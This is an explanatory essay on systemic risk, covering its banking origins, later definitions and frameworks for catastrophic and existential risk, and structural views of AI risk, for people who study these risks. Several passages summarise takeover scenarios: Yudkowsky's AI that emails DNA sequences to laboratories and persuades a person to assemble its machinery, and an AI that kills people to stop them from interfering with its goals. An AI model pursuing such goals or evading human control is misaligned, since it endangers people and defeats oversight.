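# Systemic Risk from Advanced AI: Concepts, History and Taxonomies

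## What makes a risk systemic

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system stops working, rather than just one of its parts. The system may be a country's banks, its hospitals or its power supply. The term comes from finance. People who work on disasters, public health and the environment adopted it in the early 2000s, and it is now common in writing on artificial intelligence. It is used especially for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes general-purpose AI as a cornerstone category of the European Union's AI Act, which has its own legal definition of systemic risk. Writers in these fields often use the term to mean different things, and the differences are easiest to see from the case it came from, a run on a bank.

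### The bank run

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at short notice and lends most of the money out for years. It keeps only a small reserve, because on an ordinary day few customers want their cash. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2022* (2022) that a rumour of a bank's collapse can cause the collapse, because savers rush to withdraw and the bank cannot turn its loans into cash fast enough. A saver who expects the others to run has good reason to run too, even if the bank's loans are sound.

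Suppose Bank A fails in this way, and Bank B loses the $10 million it had lent to A. Whether B survives depends on its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. If B has $6 million of capital, it fails too and defaults on its own debt to Bank C. If it has $12 million, it is weakened but survives, and the chain stops. In *What Is Systemic Risk*, Kaufman and Scott (2003) explain that for failures to spread, losses must exceed capital at each bank along the chain.

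Banks that never lent to A can suffer too. Their depositors do not know which banks made the same bad loans as A, and finding out takes time, so they move their money first and investigate later. For a while, sound banks lose deposits along with unsound ones.

Disaster researchers describe this kind of event in terms of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Schweizer and Renn note that these three aspects of risk also appear in the United Nations' Sendai Framework on disasters. The hazard is the thing that can do harm, such as the panic or A's default. Exposure is what the hazard could harm, such as B's loan to A. Vulnerability is how easily the hazard can do damage, and B's thin capital makes it more vulnerable. Renn (2008) points out in *White Paper on Risk Governance* that a hazard may never do any harm if nobody is exposed to it or if people are protected, for example by immunisation. Governments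 can address each aspect separately. Deposit insurance removes most savers' reason to panic, limits on lending between banks reduce exposure, and capital requirements reduce vulnerability.

A run on one bank threatens only part of the financial system. *Things are different today* (Renn, Lucas et al., 2017) compares it to the risk of a house burning down, since insurance and safety rules deal with both quite well. The risk becomes systemic when one bank's losses could spread far enough to endanger the national or global financial system. US law makes a similar distinction. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits up to $250,000, must normally resolve a failed bank in the way that costs it least. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the Treasury Secretary invoked a "systemic risk exception" to that rule, according to the Government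 Accountability Office's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025). The FDIC then guaranteed the uninsured deposits too. It estimates that it absorbed $16.7 billion of losses that those depositors would otherwise have borne (Congressional Research Service, *Bank Failures*, 2026).

Economists disagree about how often bank failures spread. In the Great Depression the number of banks halved in three years, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences attributes many of those failures to runs. Kaufman and Scott give runs a smaller role. They cite a study of 2,955 American bank failures between 1865 and 1936 in which runs or loss of confidence made up less than 5 percent of the causes listed; local financial distress was the most common. They also discuss the 1984 failure of Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest bank in the United States. Nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits there or had lent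 it money. The FDIC protected all of them, but congressional staff calculated how many would have lost more than their capital without that protection. The answer was 27 banks at a loss of 60 cents on the dollar and none at 10 cents, which was more than twice the actual loss. In *The Myth of Systemic Risk*, Kaufman (1999) had gone further and called systemic risk in banking "a scare term" that regulators use to justify their actions.

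This evidence is mostly American, and all of it predates the crisis of 2008, when losses on US housing loans spread through banks and markets around the world. In *Systemic Risk*, a survey for the European Central Bank, De Bandt and Hartmann (2000) also note that many tests for contagion do not control for the state of the economy, so they cannot distinguish banks that caused each other to fail from banks that failed because of the same recession. The domino chain is a clear mechanism that economists have modelled mathematically, but the historical evidence for it is much less clear.

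### How the term left finance

Kaufman and Scott define systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". The evidence of such a breakdown is that most of the parts move together, as when many banks fail at about the same time. Kaufman and Scott found that other writers used the term for a large shock to the whole economy, for a chain of failures in which each causes the next, and for a panic in which depositors pull their money from every bank that resembles one that failed.

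De Bandt and Hartmann distinguish a narrow and a broad sense of "systemic event". In the narrow sense, bad news about one institution or market, or its failure, harms others in sequence. They use "contagion" only for the strong form of this, in which previously sound institutions fail. The broad sense also includes severe shocks that hit many institutions at the same time, such as a deep recession. They define systemic risk as the risk of events strong enough to make institutions fail or markets crash.

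Renn and colleagues object that Kaufman and Scott's wording is far too broad, because when an animal dies, a single firm goes bankrupt or someone lights a match, an entire system breaks down along with most of its parts. The objection is fair, but the wording still works if anyone who calls a risk systemic first says what the system and its parts are. If the system is the banking sector and its parts are banks, one bankruptcy no longer qualifies.

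The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, applied the term "systemic risk" outside finance. Its book *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* (2003) covers natural disasters, industrial accidents, infectious diseases, terrorism and food safety, but not financial systemic risk. The OECD defines a systemic risk as one that "affects the systems on which society depends", such as health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. Limn's *Systems at Risk as Risk to the System* notes that policymakers usually call such systems critical infrastructure.

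The banking definitions are mostly about how failures are related to each other, while the OECD's is about what gets damaged. An earthquake that flattened a region's hospitals would count under the OECD's definition, whether or not the damage then spread. The OECD did warn that closer connections between people and firms multiply the channels through which harm can travel, and that either a single catastrophic event or a complex chain of events could cripple a vital system, but its definition does not require a chain. Renn and colleagues complain that the definition also sets no threshold for how large the impact must be or how heavily society must depend on the system, and they see no plausible way to set one.

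The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), an advisory body on risk policy, borrowed the term from the OECD in 2005 and changed its meaning again. In Renn's white paper for the council, "systemic" describes how any risk to health or the environment is embedded in a larger context of social, financial and economic consequences. The meaning again included spread, but now between different kinds of risk. A cattle disease, for example, can cause a trade dispute and then a political crisis.

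By 2018 the same organisation, renamed the International Risk Governance Center, had moved back towards the financial definition. IRGC's *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* (2018) describes systemic risk as a threat that works through contagion, and quotes Kaufman and Scott. Jacobzone's later work for the OECD also centres on cascades and interactions. The IRGC's examples, however, come from well outside banking. One is the Aral Sea in Central Asia. From the 1960s, irrigation projects diverted its two main rivers to cotton and wheat fields, and by 2007 the sea had shrunk to a tenth of its original size. It left a salt desert full of pesticide residues, and dust storms and contaminated water harmed people's health across the region.

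The IRGC also wrote about why systemic risks arise. Each participant is responsible for only part of the system and lacks the authority to act on all of it. Each also does better in the short run by leaving the others to reduce the risk. In overfishing, for example, a crew that catches less leaves more fish for the next boat. Neither the financial definitions nor the OECD's include this account of where a risk comes from.

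### Scale, spread and cause

A risk is *systemic by scale* if its harm would reach a whole society or economy, however that harm arises. The OECD's definition is close to this, and so is the "big shock" definition that Kaufman and Scott found in the literature.

A risk is *systemic by spread* if failure passes between connected parts, or strikes many parts at once, until the whole system stops working. This covers both of De Bandt and Hartmann's senses. The domino chain is a cascade, in which each failure causes further failures. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several parts fail together from a shared cause rather than because of one another.

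A risk is *systemic by cause* if incentives and arrangements produce it, so that correcting one person or machine would barely reduce it. Writers on AI usually call this structural risk. Kaufman and Scott use an example from banking to criticise regulators. Insured depositors have little reason to watch what their bank does, so its managers can gamble more freely. Supervisors also have an incentive to delay recognising losses until they have left office. In 1983 America's savings-and-loan associations, which were insured lenders, had a shortfall of about $25 billion. By 1995, when the government finished closing the failed ones, taxpayers had paid about $160 billion. Dismissing a reckless manager or a timid supervisor would have left the successor with the same incentives. Deposit insurance had stopped runs from spreading between banks, but it worsened a risk that was systemic by cause.

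### Three test cases

A concrete case can be systemic under one of the three meanings but not under another. In the first row of the table, a lone attacker designs the pathogen with an AI model's help.

| Case | By scale | By spread | By cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker releases a pathogen | Yes, if the outbreak is large enough | Yes for a population; for other systems, only if they fail too | No |
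| A faulty update stops thousands of firms | Depends on which firms, and for how long | Yes | No for the fault; possibly for the shared dependence |
| Companies cut safety checks because rivals do | Depends on what their products then do | No, or not yet | Yes |

The pathogen is harder to classify, because whether it is systemic by spread depends on what counts as the system. De Bandt and Hartmann call epidemics perhaps the most natural illustration of systemic risk, and if the system is a population, infection passes from person to person much as losses pass between banks. If the system is a country's hospitals or its food supply, the outbreak is systemic by spread only once illness and fear keep so many workers at home that these services break down. As for cause, the risk comes from one person, and stopping that person removes it. Competition may have led a company to release the model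 that helped the attacker, but the availability of such models to anyone who wants to do harm is a different and wider risk.

Suppose thousands of firms have built the same general-purpose AI model into their operations, and the supplier releases a faulty update. All the firms stop within the hour. No firm caused another to stop, so there is no contagion in De Bandt and Hartmann's narrow sense, but the event fits their broad one. A cascade may follow if the stopped firms include payment companies or hospitals that others rely on. Whether the harm is large enough to be systemic also depends on such firms, since a morning without office software hardly harms a whole economy. Withdrawing the update ends the incident, so the fault itself is not systemic by cause. But the reasons so many firms rely on one supplier would remain, leaving them just as exposed to the next fault. The OECD warned in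 2003 that concentration and larger scale aggregate risks.

Cutting safety checks is almost the reverse. The OECD noted that "the need to conquer markets" may override careful thought about a new technology's consequences. A company that keeps its full programme of tests while its rivals drop theirs loses time and perhaps customers. Replacing its chief executive would change little, because the company would still face the same rivals. The practice of cutting tests spreads from company to company, but nothing has stopped working yet. Like banks with thin capital, the companies are more vulnerable but still operating. Whether the harm reaches a whole society depends on what the poorly tested products do.

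The answers differ because scale is about how far harm reaches, spread is about how it travels, and cause is about what keeps producing it. The remedies differ too. De Bandt and Hartmann note that a central bank can halt contagion early by lending to the bank in trouble, whereas a shock to the whole economy calls for broader measures. Likewise, the police might stop the attacker and the supplier can withdraw its update, but stopping competitors from cutting safety takes something that binds all of them, such as a law or an enforceable agreement.

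### Systemic and catastrophic

None of these meanings requires a global catastrophe. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. An existential risk, the most severe category in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classification, is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The US government treated the danger from the bank failures of March 2023 as systemic, but the failures were nowhere near a global catastrophe. The loss of the Aral Sea ruined a region and may be irreversible, but it also falls well short of one.

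A global catastrophe can be systemic by scale without being systemic by spread. For example, if enough people were exposed to a poison that does not pass from person to person, it could kill millions across several continents while power stations, food deliveries and governments kept working.

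## Catastrophic and existential risk: from lists of hazards to paths through society

Research on global catastrophes developed largely apart from the work on banks and infrastructure. At first researchers mostly compiled lists of things that could kill everyone, such as asteroids, nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. From about 2018 several groups asked instead how a disaster would spread from its starting point to all of humanity, and why nobody would stop it. Their answers brought the field much closer to the study of systemic risk.

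### Bostrom's classes

The field's usual starting point is Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom measures a risk by its probability, its scope (the number of people at risk) and its intensity (how much harm each of them would suffer). Scope and intensity form a grid with six boxes.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
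| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to live with it, though it may be terrible, while a terminal harm kills its victims or permanently cripples them. An existential risk is both global and terminal, which includes both extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

Bostrom classes a major global recession and a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from either. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that he sets the threshold for existential risk needlessly high and relegates planetary-scale violence to a lesser category. Bostrom does say that endurable risks can be very serious. He sets existential risks apart because people have learned to manage other dangers by trial and error, and nobody can learn from an error that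 ends humanity. A more practical problem is that the grid treats each risk separately, so it cannot show that a war or recession may leave survivors less able to cope with the next disaster.

Bostrom then divides existential risks into four classes by outcome. Three of the definitions refer to a posthuman future, in which people have used technology to become far more capable and longer-lived than humans are now.

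| Class | Outcome | Where AI appears | Slow or social causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | A badly programmed superintelligence | An arms race that ends in war |
| Crunch | Humans survive but can never become posthuman | None | Exhausted resources; a world government that stops progress |
| Shriek | A posthuman world arises, but a very narrow and poor version of it | A superintelligence with faulty goals; a small group that controls one | A repressive world government |
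| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything of value | Machine intelligences that multiply and compete | Competition that erodes what people value |

A superintelligence is a machine far more intelligent than any person. In Bostrom's example, someone asks one to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He classifies this as a bang. He classifies a takeover by a superintelligence with faulty goals as a shriek if it leads to a stunted posthuman world. Because he classifies risks by their outcomes, the same programming mistake can fall into either class.

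Slow and social failures were therefore part of the scheme from the start, though Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than a bang and advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking. He took one of the whimpers more seriously and set out its steps in an appendix. Machine intelligences and uploads (human minds transferred to computers) could copy themselves almost instantly and would evolve much faster than people do. Some would spend part of their resources on what Bostrom calls hobbies, activities that people value but that bring no economic return, while others would put everything into growth. The hobbyists would own a shrinking share of total resources even if property rights were perfectly enforced, and would probably die out if they were not.

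A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but a society without the tax would eventually outcompete it. Bostrom concludes that the protection may work only if a single authority, such as a democratic world government, stands above all the competitors. Nothing malfunctions in this story and nobody intends the result, so the risk is systemic by cause. He calls the argument a suggestive narrative and not a proof. It depends on the assumption that the activities people value would cost more than they earn. (Paul Christiano later reused "whimper" and "bang" for two ways in which humanity might lose control to AI.)

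### A field arranged by hazard

In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which widened the subject from existential risks to global catastrophes. After opening chapters on background and method, the book has three parts, covering risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts. Most chapters in these parts deal with a single hazard, such as supervolcanoes, comets and asteroids, climate change, pandemics, nuclear war or nanotechnology.

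Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter on AI fits the pattern. It treats AI as a single powerful agent that may improve its own design too quickly for people to react. In one scenario, the AI works out how to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and persuades someone to mix the products. The mixture becomes the first stage of the AI's own molecular machinery, after which the AI no longer needs human help. In this account, the danger comes from the agent's goals, and the remedy is to get them right before anyone builds it. Yudkowsky has little reason to describe the surrounding society in detail, because an agent this powerful would defeat any society, however well run.

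Arranging the field by hazard let specialists write about what they knew, such as volcanoes or nuclear war. But this division made it harder to see what the disasters had in common, or how the condition of society might determine which of them became global. Some chapters of *Global Catastrophic Risks* were exceptions, such as Robin Hanson's on how social collapse could turn a disaster into extinction.

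### Systems, spread and failed prevention

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024; first published in 2018) breaks each catastrophe into three parts. The first is a critical system, meaning any system or process whose disturbance beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The second is a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and the third is the way people fail to prevent or limit the damage. Suppose a large asteroid strikes the Earth. The food system fails because dust blocks sunlight for a long time, the atmosphere carries the dust around the planet, and people lacked the technology to deflect the asteroid.

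The critical systems range from the physical conditions for life, through cells and organs, up to ecosystems, health care, food supply and utilities. The higher systems depend on the lower ones, but they also sustain the population at its present size. A long failure of water and electricity supplies, or the unrest that follows, could therefore do more harm than the original disturbance.

A regional crop failure is far from a global catastrophe unless something spreads it. Air and water can spread dust and toxins without human help. Human networks, such as airlines and the internet, can carry a threat much faster. Some threats, such as viruses and computer worms, also copy themselves. The worst cases combine these mechanisms, as when an infected passenger brings a virus onto a worldwide transport network.

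The third part separates disasters that have similar effects but different causes. One pandemic might begin because governments spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, and another because a laboratory let a pathogen escape. Both could cause the same illness and spread through air travel, but the remedies differ. For the laboratory, Avin and colleagues would look at the skill of individual workers, at staffing and incentives in the institution, and at monitoring by the authorities above it. They find a similar failure in the 2011 Fukushima accident, where the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it.

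This approach can change which measures look worth funding. Asteroid impacts, the largest volcanic eruptions and nuclear war could all darken the sky and ruin harvests, and ways of producing food without sunlight would help in all three cases. Someone working through a list of hazards might weigh the cost of such food against only one of them and reject it. Avin and colleagues add that a measure relevant to several risks is not necessarily a priority, since its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each disaster also matter. Their classification does not include those figures. Its eight sample scenarios include weaponised AI, but only as one more threat to match with systems and spread mechanisms.

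### Boring apocalypses

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which also first appeared in 2018, brought the vocabulary of disaster research into the field. They write existential risk as a product:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Hazard, exposure and vulnerability mean roughly what they did for the bank run, except that exposure is now the point where hazard and vulnerability meet. Writing risk as their product means that a risk disappears if any one of them falls to zero, and that a large value for one can make up for a small value of another. The terms have no units, so nobody could actually calculate the product.

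Liu and colleagues use this to make their main argument, that a sufficiently vulnerable society could collapse after a minor shock, or after many shocks that nobody noticed separately. They call such endings "boring apocalypses", though these still need some trigger. Earlier researchers, they say, concentrated on hazards big enough to end humanity almost regardless of how well prepared it was. They cite studies of past civilisations, some of which describe slow decline through complex interactions and others a sudden fall after a small disturbance. These cases show that collapse can begin with a small shock, but not that all of humanity could end that way, because those societies were local and most of their neighbours survived them.

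Because the authors are legal scholars, they also classify vulnerabilities by how people come to have them. Some are part of being human, such as the need for food and air. Others come from omission, such as the lack of a defence against asteroids. Negligence creates others. Electricity grids are centralised and alike, so a solar storm could disable many at once, and farmers in many countries grow the same few crops, which one plant disease could destroy. Governments also keep some vulnerabilities on purpose. For example, an intelligence agency may leave a flaw in widely used software unrepaired to exploit it against a rival. Lawyers have long dealt with omission, negligence and intent, though they can do little about the need for air.

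Liu and colleagues use AI as an example of what focusing on one hazard can miss. Governments might use AI surveillance, which does not require superintelligence, to catch someone engineering a pandemic. A totalitarian regime could use the same tools for repression. The tools might also reveal where a nuclear power hides its weapons, which could weaken deterrence by making a first strike more tempting.

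The categories are less clear in practice than in the formula. Liu and colleagues list AI among the technologies that pose existential hazards, misaligned AI as an intentional vulnerability, and AI again as a form of indirect exposure. AI can be a source of danger, a weakness in a system and a new connection through which harm travels, so two analysts could use the scheme to classify the same case differently.

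Other researchers have since studied vulnerability more directly. *No Place to Hide?* reviews which parts of the world could best withstand nuclear war, pandemics, large cyberattacks and several other catastrophes. No place is resilient against all of them. Australia does well against the widest range, but it would still depend on continued trade and cooperation. Isolation, self-sufficiency in food and good government help most often, but some protective features conflict with others. For example, an isolated island may escape a pandemic more easily but struggle to obtain spare parts.

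### Layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) follows a disaster through three stages and identifies what could stop it at each. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from happening, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making recovery impossible. The paper classifies risks separately for each stage, by origin, scaling and endgame respectively.

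The origin of a risk depends on who causes it and whether they foresee the harm. An asteroid impact is a natural risk. When a small group causes the harm, it may be unforeseen, accidental or malicious. When very many people cause it, they may not know they are doing so, as with the early burning of fossil fuels. They may also know but continue because each of them benefits, which is a commons risk, or they may be in conflict with one another.

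Scaling describes how the damage grows. A large asteroid does global harm at once, leaving no time for a response. Other disasters grow in one or two big jumps through a point of leverage, such as the command system for nuclear weapons. Cascading risks grow through many smaller steps, as epidemics do, so people have more chances to intervene. They become harder to stop if they move very fast, go unnoticed or damage the cooperation that a response requires. The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) similarly lists lost trust and the ability to bypass established response capacity among the characteristics of hazards that can escalate into global catastrophe.

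Endgame describes how a disaster reaches the last survivors. It might be everywhere, like a toxin throughout the atmosphere, or travel with people, like a virus. An intelligent enemy might hunt the survivors down. Or the disaster might leave some people alive but destroy their habitat or an ability they need to recover.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify a pandemic engineered by terrorists as malicious in origin, spreading by cascade and travelling with people. They also classify an AI that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Its origin is unforeseen, it scales by leverage, and in the endgame it deliberately pursues people. This AI is close to Yudkowsky's agent, but the classification lets readers ask what would prevent it, what would contain it and who might survive it, though the answers may be discouraging at every stage.

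The three layers give a simple formula. Let *c* be the probability that a risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe. Let *g* be the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it has happened, and *e* the probability that everyone dies, given that it has become global. The probability of extinction is then

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Halving any one of the three factors halves *p*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how easily each factor can be halved, rather than how many percentage points can be taken off it. For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 1 and hard to change, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and storing food. Where every layer has a fair chance of working, a large enough budget should be split among all three, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer run out.

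Suppose each of the three layers fails with probability 0.1, given that the earlier layers have failed. The probability of extinction is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Now suppose a single social weakness, such as widespread distrust of public authorities, doubles all three probabilities to 0.2. Extinction becomes eight times as likely, with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Getting back to 0.001 by improving resilience alone would require cutting the resilience layer's failure probability from 0.2 to 0.025.

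The multiplication works even if the layers are dependent, because *g* and *e* already take the earlier failures into account. Analysts make mistakes when they study each layer separately and multiply the averages. Suppose society is equally likely to be in the sound condition or the weakened one. Each layer then fails 15 percent of the time on average, and 0.15 cubed is about 0.0034. The correct figure is the average of the two conditions' probabilities, 0.001 and 0.008, which is 0.0045, or a third higher. The layers tend to fail together because they share a weakness, even though none of them causes another to fail.

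These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured how far distrust weakens all three layers. The mechanism has smaller precedents. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted extra flights to the one where they collided, and the congestion prevented controllers from keeping taxiing planes off the take-off runway. The attack disabled a safeguard, though it did not directly cause the collision. The paper's formula covers such effects only if the conditional probabilities are already known. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model how the layers affect one another, and that a measure can help one layer while harming another. Travel restrictions during a pandemic, for instance, may slow the spread but also delay research on a treatment.

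### Ord's risk factors

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, gave such weaknesses a central place in *The Precipice* (2020). He borrowed the term "risk factor" from public health, where it describes things like smoking, which raises the chance of dying from several diseases. An existential risk factor raises the total chance of existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one directly. Ord's main example is war between great powers, which could speed up the development of dangerous weapons and destroy the trust needed to control them.

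Ord measures what a factor contributes by comparing the present with the best achievable situation:

Contribution = Pr(*X* | *f* = *f*sq) − Pr(*X* | *f* = *f*min)

Here *X* is an existential catastrophe, *f* is the level of the factor, *f*sq is its level in the status quo, and *f*min is the lowest level anyone could achieve. The formula gives how much the risk would fall if people reduced the factor as far as possible. In the layered example, if distrust today keeps every layer at 0.2 and removing it would bring them all to 0.1, distrust contributes 0.008 − 0.001 = 0.007.

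Ord guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century would disappear if the great powers somehow knew they would not fight each other. He put the total risk at about one in six, so removing the prospect of great-power war would cut it by more than one percentage point. That is larger than his estimates for many of the hazards that researchers usually list. Both the tenth and the one in six are his own judgements, and no historical record could confirm them.

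The contributions of different factors also cannot be added up. Suppose three weaknesses each raise a different layer's probability of failure from 0.1 to 0.2. Removing any one of them would cut the total risk from 0.008 to 0.004, so each contributes 0.004. Together these contributions come to 0.012, which is more than the total risk. A ranking of risk factors can help governments decide where to start, but it does not divide the risk into separate shares, as a list of hazards seems to.

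### The dispute over values

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise the methods of existential-risk research and the moral views behind it. Both worked in the field, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argue that the field's most influential approach does not use what researchers elsewhere know about assessing risk, relies on ambiguous definitions and sorts risks into arbitrary categories.

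Cremer and Kemp found that the frameworks that do consider vulnerability and spread received few citations. By May 2021, Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk had 1,046 citations between them on Google Scholar, while the paper by Liu and colleagues had 24. Cremer and Kemp call this comparison imperfect because Bostrom's papers, from 2002 and 2013, had more time to collect citations. Adjusting for age narrows the gap, but Bostrom's papers still averaged nearly 40 citations a year each, against about eight for the newer paper.

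Their objection about values concerns what counts as losing humanity's potential. They say the dominant view, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", rests on three beliefs: transhumanism, the view that becoming posthuman would be valuable; total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being; and strong longtermism, the view that, in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever is best for the very long-run future. Given these beliefs, if humans lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress, that would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, in the same category as extinction through nuclear war.

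Cremer and Kemp say that few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Of the 760 World Transhumanist Association members surveyed in 2007, 90 percent were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but they object to a small group settling such questions for everyone, especially when its conclusions could justify extreme measures. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a powerful state might have to attack another pre-emptively to stop it from developing a technology that could destroy the biosphere.

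Some of the field's own work answers part of the criticism, because researchers were already studying vulnerability in 2021, though it was a minority interest. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, who also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, discussed the frameworks of Avin and Liu at some length in 2020 and called for more research on underlying risk factors. By 2024 a Cambridge anthology's editors described the attention to vulnerability and exposure as widely adopted, though they may have been thinking mainly of their own centre, where much of that research took place.

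On values, Ord and others reply that people who reject utilitarianism also have reasons to prevent extinction. They may feel an obligation to earlier and later generations, or think that a civilisation ought to be prudent. Cremer and Kemp answer that these are reasons to worry about extinction, but do not show that the far future should outweigh the present. Much practical work can proceed without settling this disagreement. The review *Extinction of the human species* finds it unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could plausibly kill everyone, but concludes that their likelihood and their consequences short of extinction strongly justify prevention.

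The disagreement matters when deciding whether a stable world with little technological progress is a catastrophe, because the answer depends on moral theory. Moral theory does not affect whether an infection will pass through an airport or whether a food system can survive a year without sunlight. Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of what would be lost, and the frameworks that follow a disaster's path make that easier.

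### Risk that society produces

Earlier researchers had described how a disaster moves through society but said less about where society's weaknesses come from. Arnscheidt and colleagues addressed this in 2025 in their account of systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk. They roughly define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. They treat the world's economies, governments and cultures, and the materials that pass between them, as one global system, and argue that nearly every such catastrophe would depend on how this system behaved. They suggest speaking of global catastrophic *risk* in the singular, with many contributors, instead of listing separate risks.

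Their account keeps hazards and vulnerability and adds amplification and latent risk. Amplification is the process that makes damage grow after something goes wrong. When the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground and blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, it cost billions of dollars in trade. People's reactions can also amplify harm. When food prices jump, governments may restrict exports to protect their own citizens, which usually pushes prices up further.

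Arnscheidt and colleagues picture society as a ball resting in a valley. After a small push, the ball rolls back. A harder push may take it over the ridge, and it then rolls without any further push into another valley, which could represent global collapse. A more vulnerable society sits in a shallower valley. They acknowledge that this picture leaves out a great deal, but it explains why the size of the first shock may be a poor guide to the size of the catastrophe.

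They think the potential for such amplification has grown for three main reasons. The world is more closely connected. Annual air passengers, for example, rose from two billion to four billion between 2000 and 2019. The world is also less diverse, with a few staple grains, companies and countries dominating food production. And most people now depend on technologies, such as manufactured fertiliser, that they could not replace if supply systems broke down.

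Each of these trends has benefits. Trade links, for example, let a country with a poor harvest buy food from abroad. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a comparison with a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. If the ladders are tied together, each is less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. A long run without serious accidents is therefore weak evidence of safety. The comparison does not show whether the world as a whole has become more or less dangerous. That depends on how many small failures the connections prevent and how likely a large one is, and Arnscheidt and colleagues have not measured that balance.

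Latent risk is a danger that people create now but that becomes active only if conditions change. For example, governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or an economic collapse stopped the spraying, the planet would warm very quickly when people were least able to cope. Recovery from a collapse raises a similar problem. Bostrom warned in 2002 that a new civilisation might not find enough coal and oil near the surface to industrialise again. Arnscheidt and colleagues see this as a harm that today's consumption does to a possible future, although nobody notices it as long as civilisation continues.

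Latent risk also accounts for something the layered formula omits. Two government policies with the same effects today may result in very different values of *e*, the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction.

The framework is still hard to apply to slow hazards that trigger one another, because it starts from a hazard that strikes with some probability. Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest that research on polycrisis, in which several crises become entangled, may handle such cases better. They also warn that talk of a global system can hide who is responsible. According to figures they cite, 78 companies and state producers account for more than 70 percent of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, nine states have nuclear weapons, and a handful of companies lead the development of AI.

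Those few actors also respond to incentives. Fossil-fuel companies make large profits, and nuclear states believe their weapons protect them. Arnscheidt and colleagues attribute the speed of AI development largely to economic and geopolitical pressures. The same kind of pressure produces vulnerability. A company that gives up spare capacity saves money at once but makes the supply chain more fragile for everyone who depends on it. Because the risk arises from these incentives, it is systemic by cause. But with so few actors, an agreement to change the incentives would need relatively few signatories.

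## Structural risk: harm without malice or malfunction

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe, introduced a structural view of AI risk, which looks for what is systemic by cause. Most writers on AI's dangers at the time divided them into misuse and accidents, a division Zwetsloot and Dafoe found too narrow. Misuse means using AI unethically, for example by faking a video to disrupt an election. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes.

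### The last step in the chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe complain that people who think in these terms tend to look only at the last step before the harm, when someone misused the technology or a system went wrong. They then choose remedies that act on that step, such as punishing the culprit or writing ethical guidelines for engineers. The chain of causes is often much longer, and it may be better to intervene earlier in it.

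Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Railway schedules interlocked, so a government that wanted to mobilise its army had to do so quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped to start and widen a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. Historians and political scientists still debate how much the railways mattered. If that interpretation is right, the railways contributed to the war by leaving governments with less time and fewer choices, even though nobody misused them and they worked as designed.

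Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risks from other kinds by asking how much the chance of harm would change if one agent had behaved differently. It may fall substantially if a would-be attacker loses access to a tool or a careless engineer becomes careful. In many situations, though, it would stay about the same. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

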